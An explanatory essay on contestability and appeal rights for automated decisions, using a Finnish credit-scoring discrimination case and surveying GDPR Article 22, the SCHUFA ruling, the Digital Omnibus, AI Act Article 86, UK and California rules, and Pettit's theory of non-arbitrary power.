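# Contestability and appeal rights as a test of automated decision systems

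## What it means to contest an automated decision

An automated decision is a decision about a person that a computer system makes, or that rests mainly on the system's output. Banks use such systems to decide on loans, public agencies on benefits, insurers on medical treatment, and employers on jobs. To contest a decision is to argue that it is wrong and that someone should change it. Contestability is the degree to which the people affected by a system can effectively contest its decisions. The idea appears in voluntary codes and in law, notably in Article 22 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection regulation. *Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) studied public responses to an Australian ethics framework that made contestability one of its eight core principles.

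Showing that a system decides correctly across cases requires testing, auditing or random sampling, which take expertise and access that the people affected seldom have. Appeals might substitute for this proof if anyone wronged by a decision can get it corrected. Whether they do depends on what an appeal involves, most of which can be seen in the case of a loan refused in Finland.

### A refused loan

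In July 2015 a man in his thirties from a sparsely populated part of Finland tried to buy building materials online on credit, and the credit company Svea Ekonomi turned him down. The research group AlgorithmWatch describes what happened next in *Finnish Credit Score Ruling raises Questions about Discrimination*.

An appeal begins with notice, because people cannot contest a decision they do not know about. The Finnish applicant at least knew that the company had refused him. Lyons and colleagues cite work by the AI Now Institute, an American research centre, on US states that used algorithms and failed to notify people of decisions, explained them inadequately, or gave too little information about how to appeal.

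A person contesting a decision next needs the reasons for it. The man asked for them, and the company first replied that it did not have to give them. It then said that an outside service had scored him by statistical methods, and agreed that such a score may differ from the applicant's own profile and seem unfair. That told him roughly how the company had decided, but gave him nothing he could check. Appeals still stall at this stage. HmbBfDI's *Zwischenbilanz 2025* (2025), a release from Hamburg's data protection commissioner, describes a fine on a financial company whose system had refused credit cards to several customers with good credit. When the customers asked why, the company did not give them adequate information.

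A person challenges a decision by telling someone with power over it, or over the decider, that it is wrong. The Finnish applicant petitioned the Non-Discrimination Ombudsman, a public official, who investigated for more than a year and found what the company's replies had left out. The man had no missed payments in the company's own records or the credit register, so the service had scored him on his place of residence, gender, age and mother tongue. It awarded points according to how common poor credit records were in each group, so men got fewer points than women, and Finnish speakers fewer than Swedish speakers. The company had not looked into his income.

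Review means that someone looks at the decision again. In one case, a man was refused a loan. The ombudsman tried to settle the matter, failed, and took it to the National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal. The tribunal found that the company had discriminated and that the man would have got the loan if he had been a woman or a native speaker of Swedish. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) distinguishes two standards of evidence. A person needs to show a serious possibility of error to trigger a review, but needs stronger evidence to overturn the decision. The man knew enough to get an investigation started, but the details of the scoring came from the ombudsman.

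The final step is the remedy. In March 2018 the tribunal prohibited the practice and backed its order with a conditional fine of €100,000. The company said it would appeal to the administrative court but never did. Finland's financial supervisor, FIN-FSA, later recommended that other banks consider the tribunal's interpretation of the law in their own lending. AlgorithmWatch does not report whether the man got his loan.

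The appeal route is this whole path, from notice of a decision to a reviewed outcome and its remedy. It can break at any point. Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, lists five ways:

- The person gets no reasons.
- The person gets reasons but no evidence with which to test them.
- The person has evidence and nowhere to take it.
- A forum exists, but without any settled standard for who should win.
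- The challenge succeeds and nobody corrects anything, as when a credit bureau admits a mistake and leaves the record as it was.

Each stage depends on the one before, so a gap at any stage leaves an appeal route that exists on paper but seldom lets anyone find and change a wrong decision.

### Contesting, recourse and explanation

Explaining an automated decision and enabling someone to contest it are different tasks, though people who write about these decisions often treat them as one. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) separates three aims an explanation can have: to help people understand a decision, to give them grounds to contest it, and to show them what to change for a better result next time. Advice of the third kind is called recourse.

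"Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box" gives the example of a lender that tells an applicant it refused her loan because her income was £30,000, and that it would have approved the loan at £45,000. This is a counterfactual explanation, which states how the facts would have to differ for the decision to differ. It explains the refusal and, as recourse, shows that she would need to earn £15,000 more. It helps her contest the refusal only if something in it is wrong, for instance if she already earns £45,000 and the lender has an old figure on file.

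Recourse starts from the premise that the present decision is correct. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) distinguishes it from contesting by what changes. An applicant who follows good recourse advice pays off her debts and becomes someone who will repay, so the facts about her change and the decision changes with them. An applicant who contests the decision says that she would have repaid all along and wants it corrected to match the facts. Huang and Grote call recourse cooperative, since the applicant trusts the model and wants guidance, and contesting adversarial, since the lender may prefer that she never find the mistake.

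The counterfactual that helped the Finnish applicant was that a woman with his record would have got the loan. It was worthless as recourse, but it was nearly his whole case. Huang and Grote argue that the explanation that helps someone plan is rarely the one that helps them object, because the features a decider must not use, such as race, gender or age, tend to be ones a person cannot change. A lender could therefore give every refused applicant excellent recourse advice and still leave all of them unable to contest the decision. If the decision was wrong, the advice also leaves the borrower to make up for the lender's mistake by improving a record that was already good enough.

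An explanation is also not enough to contest a decision. Stewart points out that the organisation chooses what goes into an explanation, while someone who contests a decision needs to direct the inquiry. An applicant who hears that her credit history is too short and her debts are too high understands why the lender refused her, but she still cannot tell whether it assessed her data accurately or treated similar applicants the same way.

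### A right decision and a reliable system

"Correct" can describe one decision or a whole system, and much of the disagreement about appeals comes from confusing the two. A decision is correct if it follows from the true facts and the rules the decider is meant to apply. Those rules include the law as well as the lender's own policy, so Svea Ekonomi's refusal could fit the company's criteria perfectly and still be wrong. A lender can also reason soundly from everything in the file and still turn away someone who would have repaid. A system is reliable if it has a low error rate, which is the share of all its decisions, appealed or not, that are wrong by those same rules.

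Different people have to show that a model is reliable and that one of its decisions is wrong. Huang and Grote place reliability under what they call justification, the question of whether anyone should be using the model at all. Developers and decision-makers bear the burden of establishing it, and the evidence is the model's track record over a population, which experts have to produce. A person who contests a single decision has to find the error herself.

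A reliable system can make a wrong decision about a loan in at least two ways. The first is that its data may be wrong. Huang and Grote imagine Aisha, whose bank refuses her a mortgage because her recorded debt-to-income ratio is too high. The ratio is wrong, perhaps because of a clerical error or an out-of-date record, so she has a good claim even if the model is excellent. The second is that the data may be accurate but the person unusual. Men in Finland default more often than women, according to AlgorithmWatch, so a score that uses gender might predict well across all applicants but be wrong about one careful man. If the model is right 95 times in 100, he has to show that his case is one of the five it gets wrong.

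An unreliable system can also make correct decisions. Suppose the lender's score were little better than a guess. Some of the people it refused would still be unable to repay, and the lender's own rules would require their refusal. An appeal by one of them should fail, but that would not show that the system works well.

Overall accuracy also doesn't show how many of the people a system refuses have good reason to appeal. A lender that decides 1,000 applications, refuses 100 of them, and gets 50 decisions wrong is right 95 percent of the time. Half of the people it refused have a good case if all 50 mistakes are refusals, but none of them do if all 50 are loans it should not have made.

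So a good audit cannot settle Aisha's case, and the bank could not infer its error rate from her success. A clerical error in her file might affect only her, but software applies the same method to everyone, so one case can expose a fault in the method that affects everyone. The Finnish tribunal examined one refusal and objected to a scoring method that the company could apply to any applicant.

### Three kinds of procedure

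Political philosophers have long asked whether a procedure can justify its own results. The usual starting point is the distinction in *A Theory of Justice* (Rawls, 1999) between perfect, imperfect and pure procedural justice.

Perfect procedural justice requires a standard for the right outcome that is independent of the procedure, and a procedure that is sure to reach that outcome. Rawls's example is dividing a cake. Equal shares are fair, and if the person who cuts must take the last piece, that person will cut equally to get as much as possible. Rawls thought perfect procedural justice was rare, if not impossible, in cases of much practical interest.

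In imperfect procedural justice, there is still an independent standard for the right outcome, but no procedure is sure to meet it. A criminal trial, for example, should convict the defendant if and only if the defendant committed the offence. Even properly conducted trials will sometimes convict an innocent person or free a guilty one.

Pure procedural justice has no independent standard for judging the outcome. If people freely make a series of fair bets and nobody cheats, the final distribution of the money is fair, whatever it is. Rawls adds that the procedure makes the outcome fair only if people actually carry it out, a condition that matters for appeals. It is not enough that a fair series of bets could have produced the same distribution.

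*Procedural justice* (2015), an entry in *The Cambridge Rawls Lexicon*, distinguishes pure procedural justice, where a just procedure makes the outcome just, from the perfect and imperfect kinds, where we judge the procedure by the outcomes it produces.

An appeal against a refused loan looks mostly like a trial. There is a fact about what Aisha owes and a rule about what debt ratio the bank accepts, and a reviewer may get either wrong. If the appeal is an imperfect procedure, its value depends on how often it reaches the right answer, and somebody has to check its decisions against the facts and the rule. This is a problem for anyone who wants appeals to replace proof that the system works, because they would then need proof that the appeal works.

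Some parts of a lending decision fit the trial model less well, such as how much risk of default the lender should accept and whether it may count an applicant's youth. Freiesleben and colleagues treat the risk threshold as an ethical choice the lender has to make, and inspecting the file will not reveal the correct threshold. Svea Ekonomi's country manager maintained that no outside body should define the company's credit criteria, but the tribunal plainly thought the law limited them. A fair procedure may be the best anyone can offer in such disputes. But disagreement about a standard does not show that no standard exists, so it would be too quick to treat these questions as bets.

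### How an appeal might stand in for proof

There are three things an appeal route could do that would make proof of correctness less necessary, and each asks something different of it.

Contesting a decision could supply evidence about errors. Stewart argues that people who can test decisions with their own evidence uncover defects that the organisation would otherwise miss. The Finnish case did this on a small scale. The ombudsman said in a statement on the website of Equinet, the network of European equality bodies, that other lenders used similar scoring, as far as the office knew. But appeals would measure how well a system works only if the people who received wrong decisions came forward and the reviewers recognised the errors. Those who argue that a system must be shown to work before anyone uses it do so because they doubt that this would happen.

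Contesting a decision could repair errors. On this view, a lender doesn't need to know its error rate as long as the people it wrongly refuses can get the refusal reversed while the loan is still useful to them. The argument that appeals are a cheaper way to correct errors depends mainly on repair, but it also depends on evidence when complaints are expected to show a company what to fix. By the measure of repair, the Finnish case is a doubtful success, because the order came more than two and a half years after the man tried to buy his building materials and addressed the company's future conduct.

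An appeal could also make a decision acceptable to the person who loses, even while the two sides still dispute whether it was correct. The argument that a fair route of appeal is enough depends on this possibility. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) gives a version of the idea. On this account, people who live under a system ask whether it has the right to decide about them as well as whether it is accurate, and an accurate decision will look arbitrary without reasons they can follow. They need a credible second look, with a challenge that is open to them, an impartial reviewer and an effective remedy. Abiri does not offer this as a replacement for safety or accuracy, and uses "legitimacy" in a sociological sense, for what the public believes about those who hold power. The claim that appeals can stand in for proof needs the further premise that this belief is deserved, and it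 might not be, since a courteous and impartial hearing might reconcile people to a lender whose refusals are mostly mistaken.

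## The legal rights to contest a decision and to have it explained

The Finnish applicant won his case under discrimination law in March 2018. Two months later the GDPR began to apply across the European Union, introducing a right aimed specifically at decisions that software makes about people. The EU has since passed a second law, the AI Act of 2024, which regulates AI systems much as older laws regulate products and includes a separate right to an explanation. The United Kingdom and California have their own rules, and both let an organisation offer an appeal instead of a stricter protection.

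### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22(1) of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. A decision is solely automated if no human plays a meaningful part in it. The GDPR's recitals, which are explanatory notes that come before its articles and help courts interpret them, give the example of an online credit application that is refused automatically. Article 22 does not apply if a loan officer weighs a score as one factor among several and reaches an independent judgment.

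The wording is that of a right, which would suggest that somebody has to invoke it. The EU's Court of Justice reads it as a prohibition instead. A lender that takes solely automated decisions is therefore breaking the law from its first refusal, whether or not anyone complains, unless it can rely on one of the exceptions in paragraph 2:

- The decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person.
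- A law of the EU or of a member state authorises the decision and lays down suitable safeguards.
- The person has given explicit consent.

Under paragraph 3, an organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. Paragraph 3 does not cover decisions that a law authorises; that law sets the safeguards instead. If an agency refuses someone a benefit under such a law, their right of appeal may be generous or limited, depending on the country. Paragraph 4 prohibits solely automated decisions that use sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnic origin, unless the person has explicitly consented or a law permits them for reasons of substantial public interest.

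Under the GDPR, an organisation therefore has to qualify for an exception before it can automate a decision. Offering an appeal is a condition of using the exception, not a substitute for qualifying.

Article 22 leaves almost entirely open what an appeal must involve. The organisation itself provides the human intervention, so a lender can review its own refusals. There is no rule about what evidence the reviewer must look at, who has to prove what, whether the refusal stands during the review, or when a challenge should succeed. The organisation also does not have to repair a fault in its system that a successful challenge has exposed. A lender could have an employee read each complaint, confirm the refusal and send a letter, and an applicant would struggle to show from Article 22 alone that this was inadequate.

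Other parts of the GDPR fill some of the gaps. Organisations that take solely automated decisions must tell people so and give them "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice interpreted that phrase in its 2025 Dun & Bradstreet judgment. Organisations normally have one month to report what they have done about a request. If they refuse it, they must give reasons and say that the person can go to a regulator or a court. People can also have inaccurate data corrected, which would help Aisha, the mortgage applicant with the wrong debt ratio on file, before she contested anything.

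Together, these provisions give people notice, some reasons and a forum for complaints. But the forum has no settled standard for deciding who should win, which is one of the gaps on Stewart's list. In some fields another law supplies that standard. A benefits claimant who meets the statutory conditions is entitled to the money, and the Finnish applicant could point to a ban on discrimination. A lender, however, usually has no duty to lend to anyone, so an applicant who shows that a bank misapplied its own lending policy may still have no legal claim to the loan.

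### When a credit score is itself the decision

Many lenders buy their credit scores from a credit bureau, so it can be unclear whether the lender or the bureau has made the decision. The Court of Justice ruled on this question in December 2023, in a case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA.

A bank had refused a loan to an applicant, whom the judgment calls OQ, after SCHUFA supplied a poor score. OQ asked SCHUFA what data it held and demanded that it delete entries OQ considered wrong. SCHUFA disclosed the score and described its method in general terms, but withheld each factor's weight as a trade secret. The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse declined to act against SCHUFA. OQ sued, and the administrative court in Wiesbaden asked the Court of Justice whether Article 22 covered the score.

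SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that the bank made the decision. If that was right, Article 22 might have applied to neither of them. It would not have covered SCHUFA, which made no decision, and a bank could have avoided it by having an employee sign off the refusal. The applicant would also have had to ask the bank for reasons, though the bank would not know how SCHUFA had arrived at the score.

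The Court avoided this result by reading "decision" broadly. It held that calculating the score is itself a solely automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score in choosing whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The German court had found that a poor score led banks to refuse loans in almost all cases.

The judgment makes the bureau answerable for the part of the process that only the bureau understands. By the same reasoning, the outside service that scored the Finnish applicant would now have to comply with Article 22 itself if Svea Ekonomi relied heavily enough on its scores. But a bureau can only correct a score, not grant a loan, so an applicant who wins against the bureau has to go back to the lender and ask again. The applicant also has to show that lenders draw strongly on the score. The best evidence would be the share of people with low scores who get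 loans anyway, which the lenders know but the applicant does not.

### The attempt to rewrite Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments meant to simplify the EU's digital laws. One amendment would have recast Article 22 as a permission for organisations to take solely automated decisions where a contract, a law or consent allowed it. AK Europa's *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026), a critique from the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, describes this as moving away from a general ban in order to make automated decisions easier.

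The two versions are logically close, since "forbidden unless" and "allowed only if" cover the same cases when the conditions match. They differ partly because courts tend to read exceptions to a prohibition narrowly, and a person can invoke a right more easily than the limits on somebody else's permission. The Commission also wanted to loosen the contract exception, so that an automated decision could count as necessary for a contract even where a human could have made it. EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, opposed the GDPR changes as a whole. Its *Beyond Simplification* (2026) argues that they go well beyond streamlining procedures and would lower protection.

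The member states, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, resisted the change of structure early on. According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), the Council's first compromise text left it out. In April 2026 the Council presidency circulated a second compromise with an explanatory note (Council of the EU, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)*, 2026). Under this version, Article 22 would remain a prohibition with limited exemptions, and people would keep their right. However, a recital would still loosen the contract exception, so that an automated decision could count as necessary for a contract even if automation were not the only way to take it.

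This matters even though it appears only in a recital. If a bank still employs loan officers, an applicant can argue today that an automated refusal was not necessary, because an officer could have decided, and that the bank therefore broke the prohibition. The recital would greatly weaken that argument. More decisions would then fall under the contract exception, where people's protection consists of human intervention, a chance to give their view and the right to contest the decision. The April compromise kept the prohibition but would make people rely more on appeals.

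According to the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a note to the member states' ambassadors, the presidency had produced five compromise texts by the end of June, with changes to fourteen articles of the GDPR. The Council agreed on a negotiating mandate on 21 October 2026 and announced it the same day in *Digital rulebook* (2026).

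Accounts of the mandate cover personal data, research, cookies and AI training in detail but give little attention to automated decisions. A summary by SCL, a British association for technology lawyers, does not mention Article 22, and neither does the fuller list of GDPR changes in the law firm Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026). Lifting the prohibition would have been a large change to leave out, so the Council probably kept it. But the wording on automated decisions may have changed between the April and October texts, as another provision did. In April the presidency proposed dropping a provision that would give companies a legal basis for processing personal data in AI. The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*, drawing on the privacy group noyb, reports that the Council restored it in October.

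The European Parliament has yet to adopt a position. Its civil liberties and industry committees published a joint draft report in June 2026. MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026) says it largely keeps the safeguards on automated decisions proposed in an earlier draft. Parliament as a whole may be less protective. The Paypers reports that most members of the centre-right European People's Party have leaned towards looser digital rules, while the centre-left has defended the existing ones and far-right groups have increasingly opposed the proposals. On 24 November 2026, the law firm Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026) reported that talks between the two institutions were still on hold pending Parliament's position. Article 22 keeps its original wording until those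 talks finish.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

Most of the duties in the AI Act concern high-risk systems. The Act distinguishes the provider, who develops a system, from the deployer, such as a bank or benefits agency, that uses it. Article 86 gives the person affected a right against the deployer. The current text is in the Commission's online edition, AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives this right to anyone subject to a decision that a deployer took on the basis of a high-risk system's output. The decision must have legal effects or affect the person in a similarly significant way, as under the GDPR. The person must also consider that it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights, and their own view is enough. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 does not require the decision to be based solely on automated processing, so it can cover a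 loan refusal by an officer who treated a score as one factor among several.

The right covers the systems in Annex III of the Act, except those that serve as safety components of critical infrastructure such as water and electricity supply. According to the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the list includes systems for selecting job applicants, admitting students, assessing eligibility for public benefits, scoring creditworthiness, and examining applications for asylum or visas. The entries are specific and leave some decisions out. The entry on credit scoring excludes systems that detect financial fraud. The entry on life and health insurance covers risk assessment and pricing, which does not obviously include a private insurer's refusal to pay for a treatment.

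The deployer has to explain clearly and meaningfully what role the system played in the decision-making procedure and what the main elements of the decision were. In Aisha's case the bank might have to tell her that a model had rated her a high risk, that an employee had followed the rating and that her debt-to-income ratio was the main reason. It is less clear whether the bank would also have to state the ratio it used. She could get the figure through her GDPR right of access to her own data, and she would need it because the explanation would seem sound until she saw that the ratio was wrong.

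Two further paragraphs of Article 86 allow EU or national law to create exceptions to the right and limit it to cases where no other EU law already provides it. The GDPR already requires meaningful information about the logic involved in solely automated decisions, so Article 86 adds most where a human took part.

Article 86 gives people no right to have a decision reviewed or changed. Another article of the Act lets them complain to the authority that supervises the market in AI systems, but that authority enforces the Act and does not decide whether Aisha gets her mortgage. The Act's recitals describe the explanation as a basis on which people can exercise their rights, so the drafters evidently expected those rights to come from elsewhere.

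The GDPR's right to contest does not apply to decisions in which a human took a real part. An applicant whose loan officer reached an independent judgment can get an explanation under the AI Act but has no right to contest the refusal under either law. The EU's 2023 directive on consumer credit, which national laws had to apply from 20 November 2026, gives borrowers the right to an explanation, to express a view and to request a review whenever the credit assessment involves automated processing. It does not cover mortgages, and people refused a job or a university place have to look to other laws.

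### Testing and accuracy duties, and their postponement

The AI Act protects people mainly through requirements on the system as a whole. Under Chapter III, the provider of a high-risk system must identify and manage its risks, test it against measures chosen in advance, and design it to reach an appropriate level of accuracy. Annex IV lists the records the provider must keep, including the testing procedures and the data used in them, signed and dated test reports, the expected overall accuracy, the accuracy for particular groups of people, and any potentially discriminatory effects.

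These duties come closer than anything else in EU law to requiring system-level proof, meaning evidence that a system decides correctly across cases, but they still fall some way short. The Act sets no maximum error rate, and providers of most Annex III systems assess their own compliance without an outside body. For a credit score, the provider first decides what accuracy is appropriate, and a regulator may later review that decision.

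The duties also do not apply yet. Regulation 2026/1744, the part of the Digital Omnibus that deals with AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the Act's rules on high-risk systems were due to start. It postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III until 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the delay was meant to give businesses more time because many technical standards and guidelines were unfinished.

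The postponement does not affect Article 86, which is in Chapter IX. Under the amended Article 113, the Act applies from 2 August 2026 with listed exceptions, and Article 86 is not one of them. White & Case also notes that the deferral is limited to Chapter III. On the face of the text, people have therefore had a right to an explanation since August 2026.

There is a serious argument that the right applies to hardly anyone yet. Article 6, which classifies Annex III systems as high-risk, is in a postponed section. More importantly, under the amended Article 111, if a high-risk system was on the market or in service before Chapter III's application date, the Act applies to its provider and deployer only if the system's design changes significantly from that date on. Every credit-scoring system in use today predates the December 2027 application date, so a bank could argue that it owes no explanations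 now and will owe none later if it does not significantly change the design. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

An applicant could answer that the transitional rule exists to spare companies from rebuilding old systems, which explaining a decision does not require. The legislature also could have postponed Article 86 but did not. But Article 111 limits how the whole Regulation applies to these companies and makes no exception for explanations. Its wording seems to favour the bank, unless a court reads it in light of its purpose.

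If the applicant is right, the protections take effect in an odd order. For sixteen months, people can demand an explanation of a decision even though the Act does not yet require the provider to test the system behind it or the deployer to disclose the system's use. The disclosure duty is in Article 26(11), which requires deployers to tell people when they use a high-risk system to make or help make decisions about them. Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament and Council of the EU reached provisional agreement* lists it among the provisions that the Omnibus would give a new date. The GDPR's duty of notice covers only solely automated decisions, so an applicant whose loan officer gave a score only some weight may have a right to an explanation and no way of knowing it.

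A district court in Sofia, Bulgaria, has put questions about Article 86 to the Court of Justice. In November 2024 it was hearing a dispute between the phone company Yettel and a customer over automatically generated bills. *Case C-806/24, YETTEL BULGARIA* (Official Journal of the EU, 2025) sets out the Sofia court's seventeen questions. The court asked whether the customer may learn which algorithm and parameters produced a bill, whether a judge may demand the source code, and whether a human judge may review the automated decision. It also asked whether a customer can have to pay part of the legal costs if the company explained its algorithm only after going to court.

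Affirmative answers would bring the right to an explanation much closer to a right of appeal, in which a judge could examine how the system works. The case is poorly suited to establishing this, because phone bills are not in Annex III and the court sent its questions twenty months before Article 86 began to apply. The question about costs is probably the most useful for people in the customer's position, since someone who can find out how a bill was calculated only by defending a lawsuit may well pay a wrong bill.

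### Laws that accept an appeal in place of something else

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK version of Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which came into force in February 2026.

Article 22A defines a solely automated decision as one without meaningful human involvement, and a significant decision as one with a legal or similarly significant effect. Article 22B restricts solely automated decisions chiefly where they use sensitive data. For other personal data the general prohibition has gone, so a British lender no longer has to show that automation is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the applicant's consent. It needs only an ordinary legal basis for using the data and the safeguards in Article 22C. The lender must tell people about the decisions it has taken and let them make representations,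 obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Article 22D lets a minister make regulations about the safeguards and what counts as meaningful involvement.

This law replaces a prohibition with a right of appeal. In exchange, the British safeguards also cover significant decisions that rest on a statute, which paragraph 3 of the EU article leaves out, so more people may have a right to contest. But Article 22C is no clearer than Article 22 about what "contest" means, and people now have to rely on that right more. Under the EU text, a person who can't show that a decision was wrong may still be able to show that the lender had no right to automate it. That argument is no longer available for most decisions in Britain.

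California's rules on automated decisions start with a right to opt out, which lets a consumer tell a business not to use the technology to make a significant decision. The rules apply where the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in lending, housing, education, employment or healthcare. The state's privacy regulator completed them in September 2025, and businesses that already use the technology for such decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

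A business does not have to offer the opt-out if it offers what the rules call a human appeal. To use this exception, it must appoint a reviewer who knows how to interpret the technology's output and has authority to change the decision. It must also explain how to appeal and let the consumer submit supporting information. These requirements go further than either version of Article 22, since an employee who could only confirm refusals would not qualify as a reviewer.

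A consumer can opt out before anything has gone wrong and without giving a reason, whereas an appeal helps only after an adverse decision, and only if the person notices it and makes the effort to appeal. A business that expected few appeals would find it cheaper to offer an appeal than an opt-out, but its customers might be the ones who most need the opt-out. The rules also cover fewer loans than they seem to, because California's privacy law exempts personal information that a federal financial privacy law already covers.

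California has another exception for some decisions about hiring, admissions, work allocation and pay. A business need not offer an opt-out or an appeal if it uses the technology solely for that purpose and the technology works for the purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. An employer can therefore avoid offering the opt-out either by letting rejected applicants appeal or by meeting these conditions.

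### Which laws require an appeal route and which require proof

| Law | Right to contest | Evidence about the system | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Yes, for solely automated decisions under a contract or consent | Impact assessment, under a separate article | May 2018 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | No, an explanation only | None | August 2026 on its face |
| AI Act, Chapter III | No | Risk management, testing and accuracy records | December 2027 for Annex III systems |
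| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | Yes, for significant solely automated decisions | Impact assessment, under a separate article | February 2026 |
| California's rules | Yes, if the business chooses the appeal over the opt-out | Risk assessment; a working system is an alternative for some work and education decisions | January 2027 for existing uses |

Article 22 of the GDPR and its British successor require an appeal route. The impact assessments required alongside them are weak evidence, because an organisation must describe the risks to people and its plans for reducing them but need not measure how often it decides wrongly. Chapter III of the AI Act requires something much closer to proof, but no appeal route. Article 86 of the same Act requires neither, though the explanation it provides for could help someone who has a right to contest the decision under another law.

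California's rules contain both, and are the only ones here that treat them as alternatives. Their standard for the system, that it "works for the business's purpose", is undemanding because it sets no error rate and requires no outside test. A hiring tool could serve an employer's purpose by cutting a thousand applications to fifty while rejecting many people who would have done the job well.

From December 2027, a lender in the EU that introduces a new, fully automated scoring system will need a system tested under the AI Act and a way for applicants to contest refusals under the GDPR. Neither law connects these requirements, so the lender must hear challenges however accurate the system is, and the provider's duty to test it doesn't depend on how many refusals the lender reverses. The provider keeps its test records for the authorities, and Article 86 of the AI Act gives applicants no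 right to see them. An applicant who suspects that the system is less accurate for people like them will have to contest a refusal without the figures that could show it.

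## The case that a fair route of appeal is enough

A bank or agency that makes decisions about people has power over them. Some philosophers and legal scholars think it may use that power only if those people can challenge how it does so. This reason for valuing the right to contest a decision has little to do with accuracy. If they are right, and if the bank or agency owes people nothing else, a fair route of appeal could justify an automated system that nobody has shown to be correct.

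### Power that people can contest

The political philosopher Philip Pettit gave the idea its best-known form in *Republicanism* (1997). He argues that a person is unfree if someone else can interfere in their life at will, even if that other person never does. The usual example is a slave with a kind master, who may leave the slave alone for years. The slave still lives well only while the master's good mood lasts. Pettit calls this domination, and he calls the master's power arbitrary because nothing forces the master to take account of the slave's interests and opinions.

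Governments have to interfere with people, for instance by taxing them, so Pettit needs to explain how their power can be non-arbitrary. His answer is that people must always be able to contest a decision effectively, rather than consent to it, since nobody consents to every tax. For this, the decider has to give reasons that people can dispute, and there must be a channel for objections and a forum that hears them properly. People may still lose, but in *On the People's Terms* (2012) Pettit adds that they should be able to put a loss down to tough luck, and not to the will of someone who has power over them.

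A lender with an accurate scoring system is in some ways like the kind master in Pettit's argument. It may have treated an applicant correctly every time, but she is still at its mercy if it can change the model tomorrow and owes her no answer. Good test results show how the lender has used its power so far. A legal duty to test limits the lender, but the applicant has to rely on the regulator to enforce it. Pettit's argument covers private power as well as the state's, though it has more force against a benefits agency, because a claimant cannot go to a different one.

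The legal scholars Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban reached a similar view from American law in 2021. Due process is the constitutional principle that the state must give people notice and a hearing when it takes something important from them. Its defenders say that hearings catch mistakes and treat people as having a say in the matter. Kaminski and Urban argue that these reasons still apply when software makes the decision, and that they also support a right to contest private companies' decisions. American proposals at the time relied mostly on audits and impact assessments of whole systems, which don't give individuals a hearing.

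A right to contest decisions can work at scale between private parties. Kaminski and Urban examined several such schemes, including the American procedure for disputing a credit card charge. The card issuer must investigate by a deadline and cannot collect the disputed amount in the meantime. These rules are much more specific than Article 22 of the GDPR.

Abiri's main example of a system that works well without public acceptance is social media. Platforms gave people far more reach than they had before, yet they still faced a crisis because the public doubted that a few companies should set the rules for speech. Abiri's remedy is partly to have recognised public institutions make the rules and to explain them in familiar terms. The rest is the credible second look, and Abiri is fairly demanding about what makes one credible:

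- The company cannot choose which cases the reviewers may hear.
- Reviewers have guaranteed access to the record, including material about the system if the decision depends on it.
- Deadlines are short and public, and silence does not count as a refusal.
- A public register lists appeals, their outcomes and any changes to the rules that followed.

### The argument in steps

None of these writers claims that an appeal makes testing unnecessary, and Kaminski and Urban want a right to contest in addition to regulation of whole systems. Anyone who wants the stronger conclusion has to go further than they do. The argument would run roughly like this:

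1. A bank or agency may decide about people only if its power over them is not arbitrary.
2. Its power is not arbitrary if those people can effectively contest its decisions.
3. A fair appeal route lets them do so.
4. A decider whose power is not arbitrary owes people no further justification for relying on a system.
5. So a decider that offers a fair appeal route may rely on an automated system without first showing that it decides correctly.

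Pettit's work supports the link between contestation and arbitrary power. The claim that a decider who offers a fair appeal owes people nothing further goes beyond that work, and most of the disagreement should be about this claim. It implies that a decider can give people everything they are entitled to while making an unknown number of mistakes, which is more plausible for some decisions than for others.

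### Decisions without an agreed answer

Francie Latour was shopping for groceries when a man shouted a racist insult at her two young sons. She described the incident on Facebook and repeated his words. Within 20 minutes Facebook deleted the post for violating its standards. Vaccaro, Xiao and colleagues used the case in workshops with people from groups that moderation had harmed (*Contestability For Content Moderation*, 2021).

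People could agree on what Latour wrote and why, and still disagree about whether a platform should allow it. Some people think a slur does harm wherever it appears, while others think that banning it here silences the people it was aimed at. Similarly, two assessors of need may agree that a disabled man can cook a meal, that it takes him two hours and that it hurts, and still disagree about whether he needs help with cooking.

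This makes system-level proof much harder to obtain. To measure a moderation system's error rate, someone has to collect posts and label each one as hateful or not. A score of 95 percent then means that the system agrees with the labellers 95 percent of the time. That is useful to know, but it can't settle whether the labellers were right about posts like Latour's, which is the point in dispute. A critic who demands proof of correctness before anyone uses the system wants something a test can provide only after someone has taken a side in that dispute. An open and impartial way to argue about the standard seems like a better answer than a slightly higher accuracy score.

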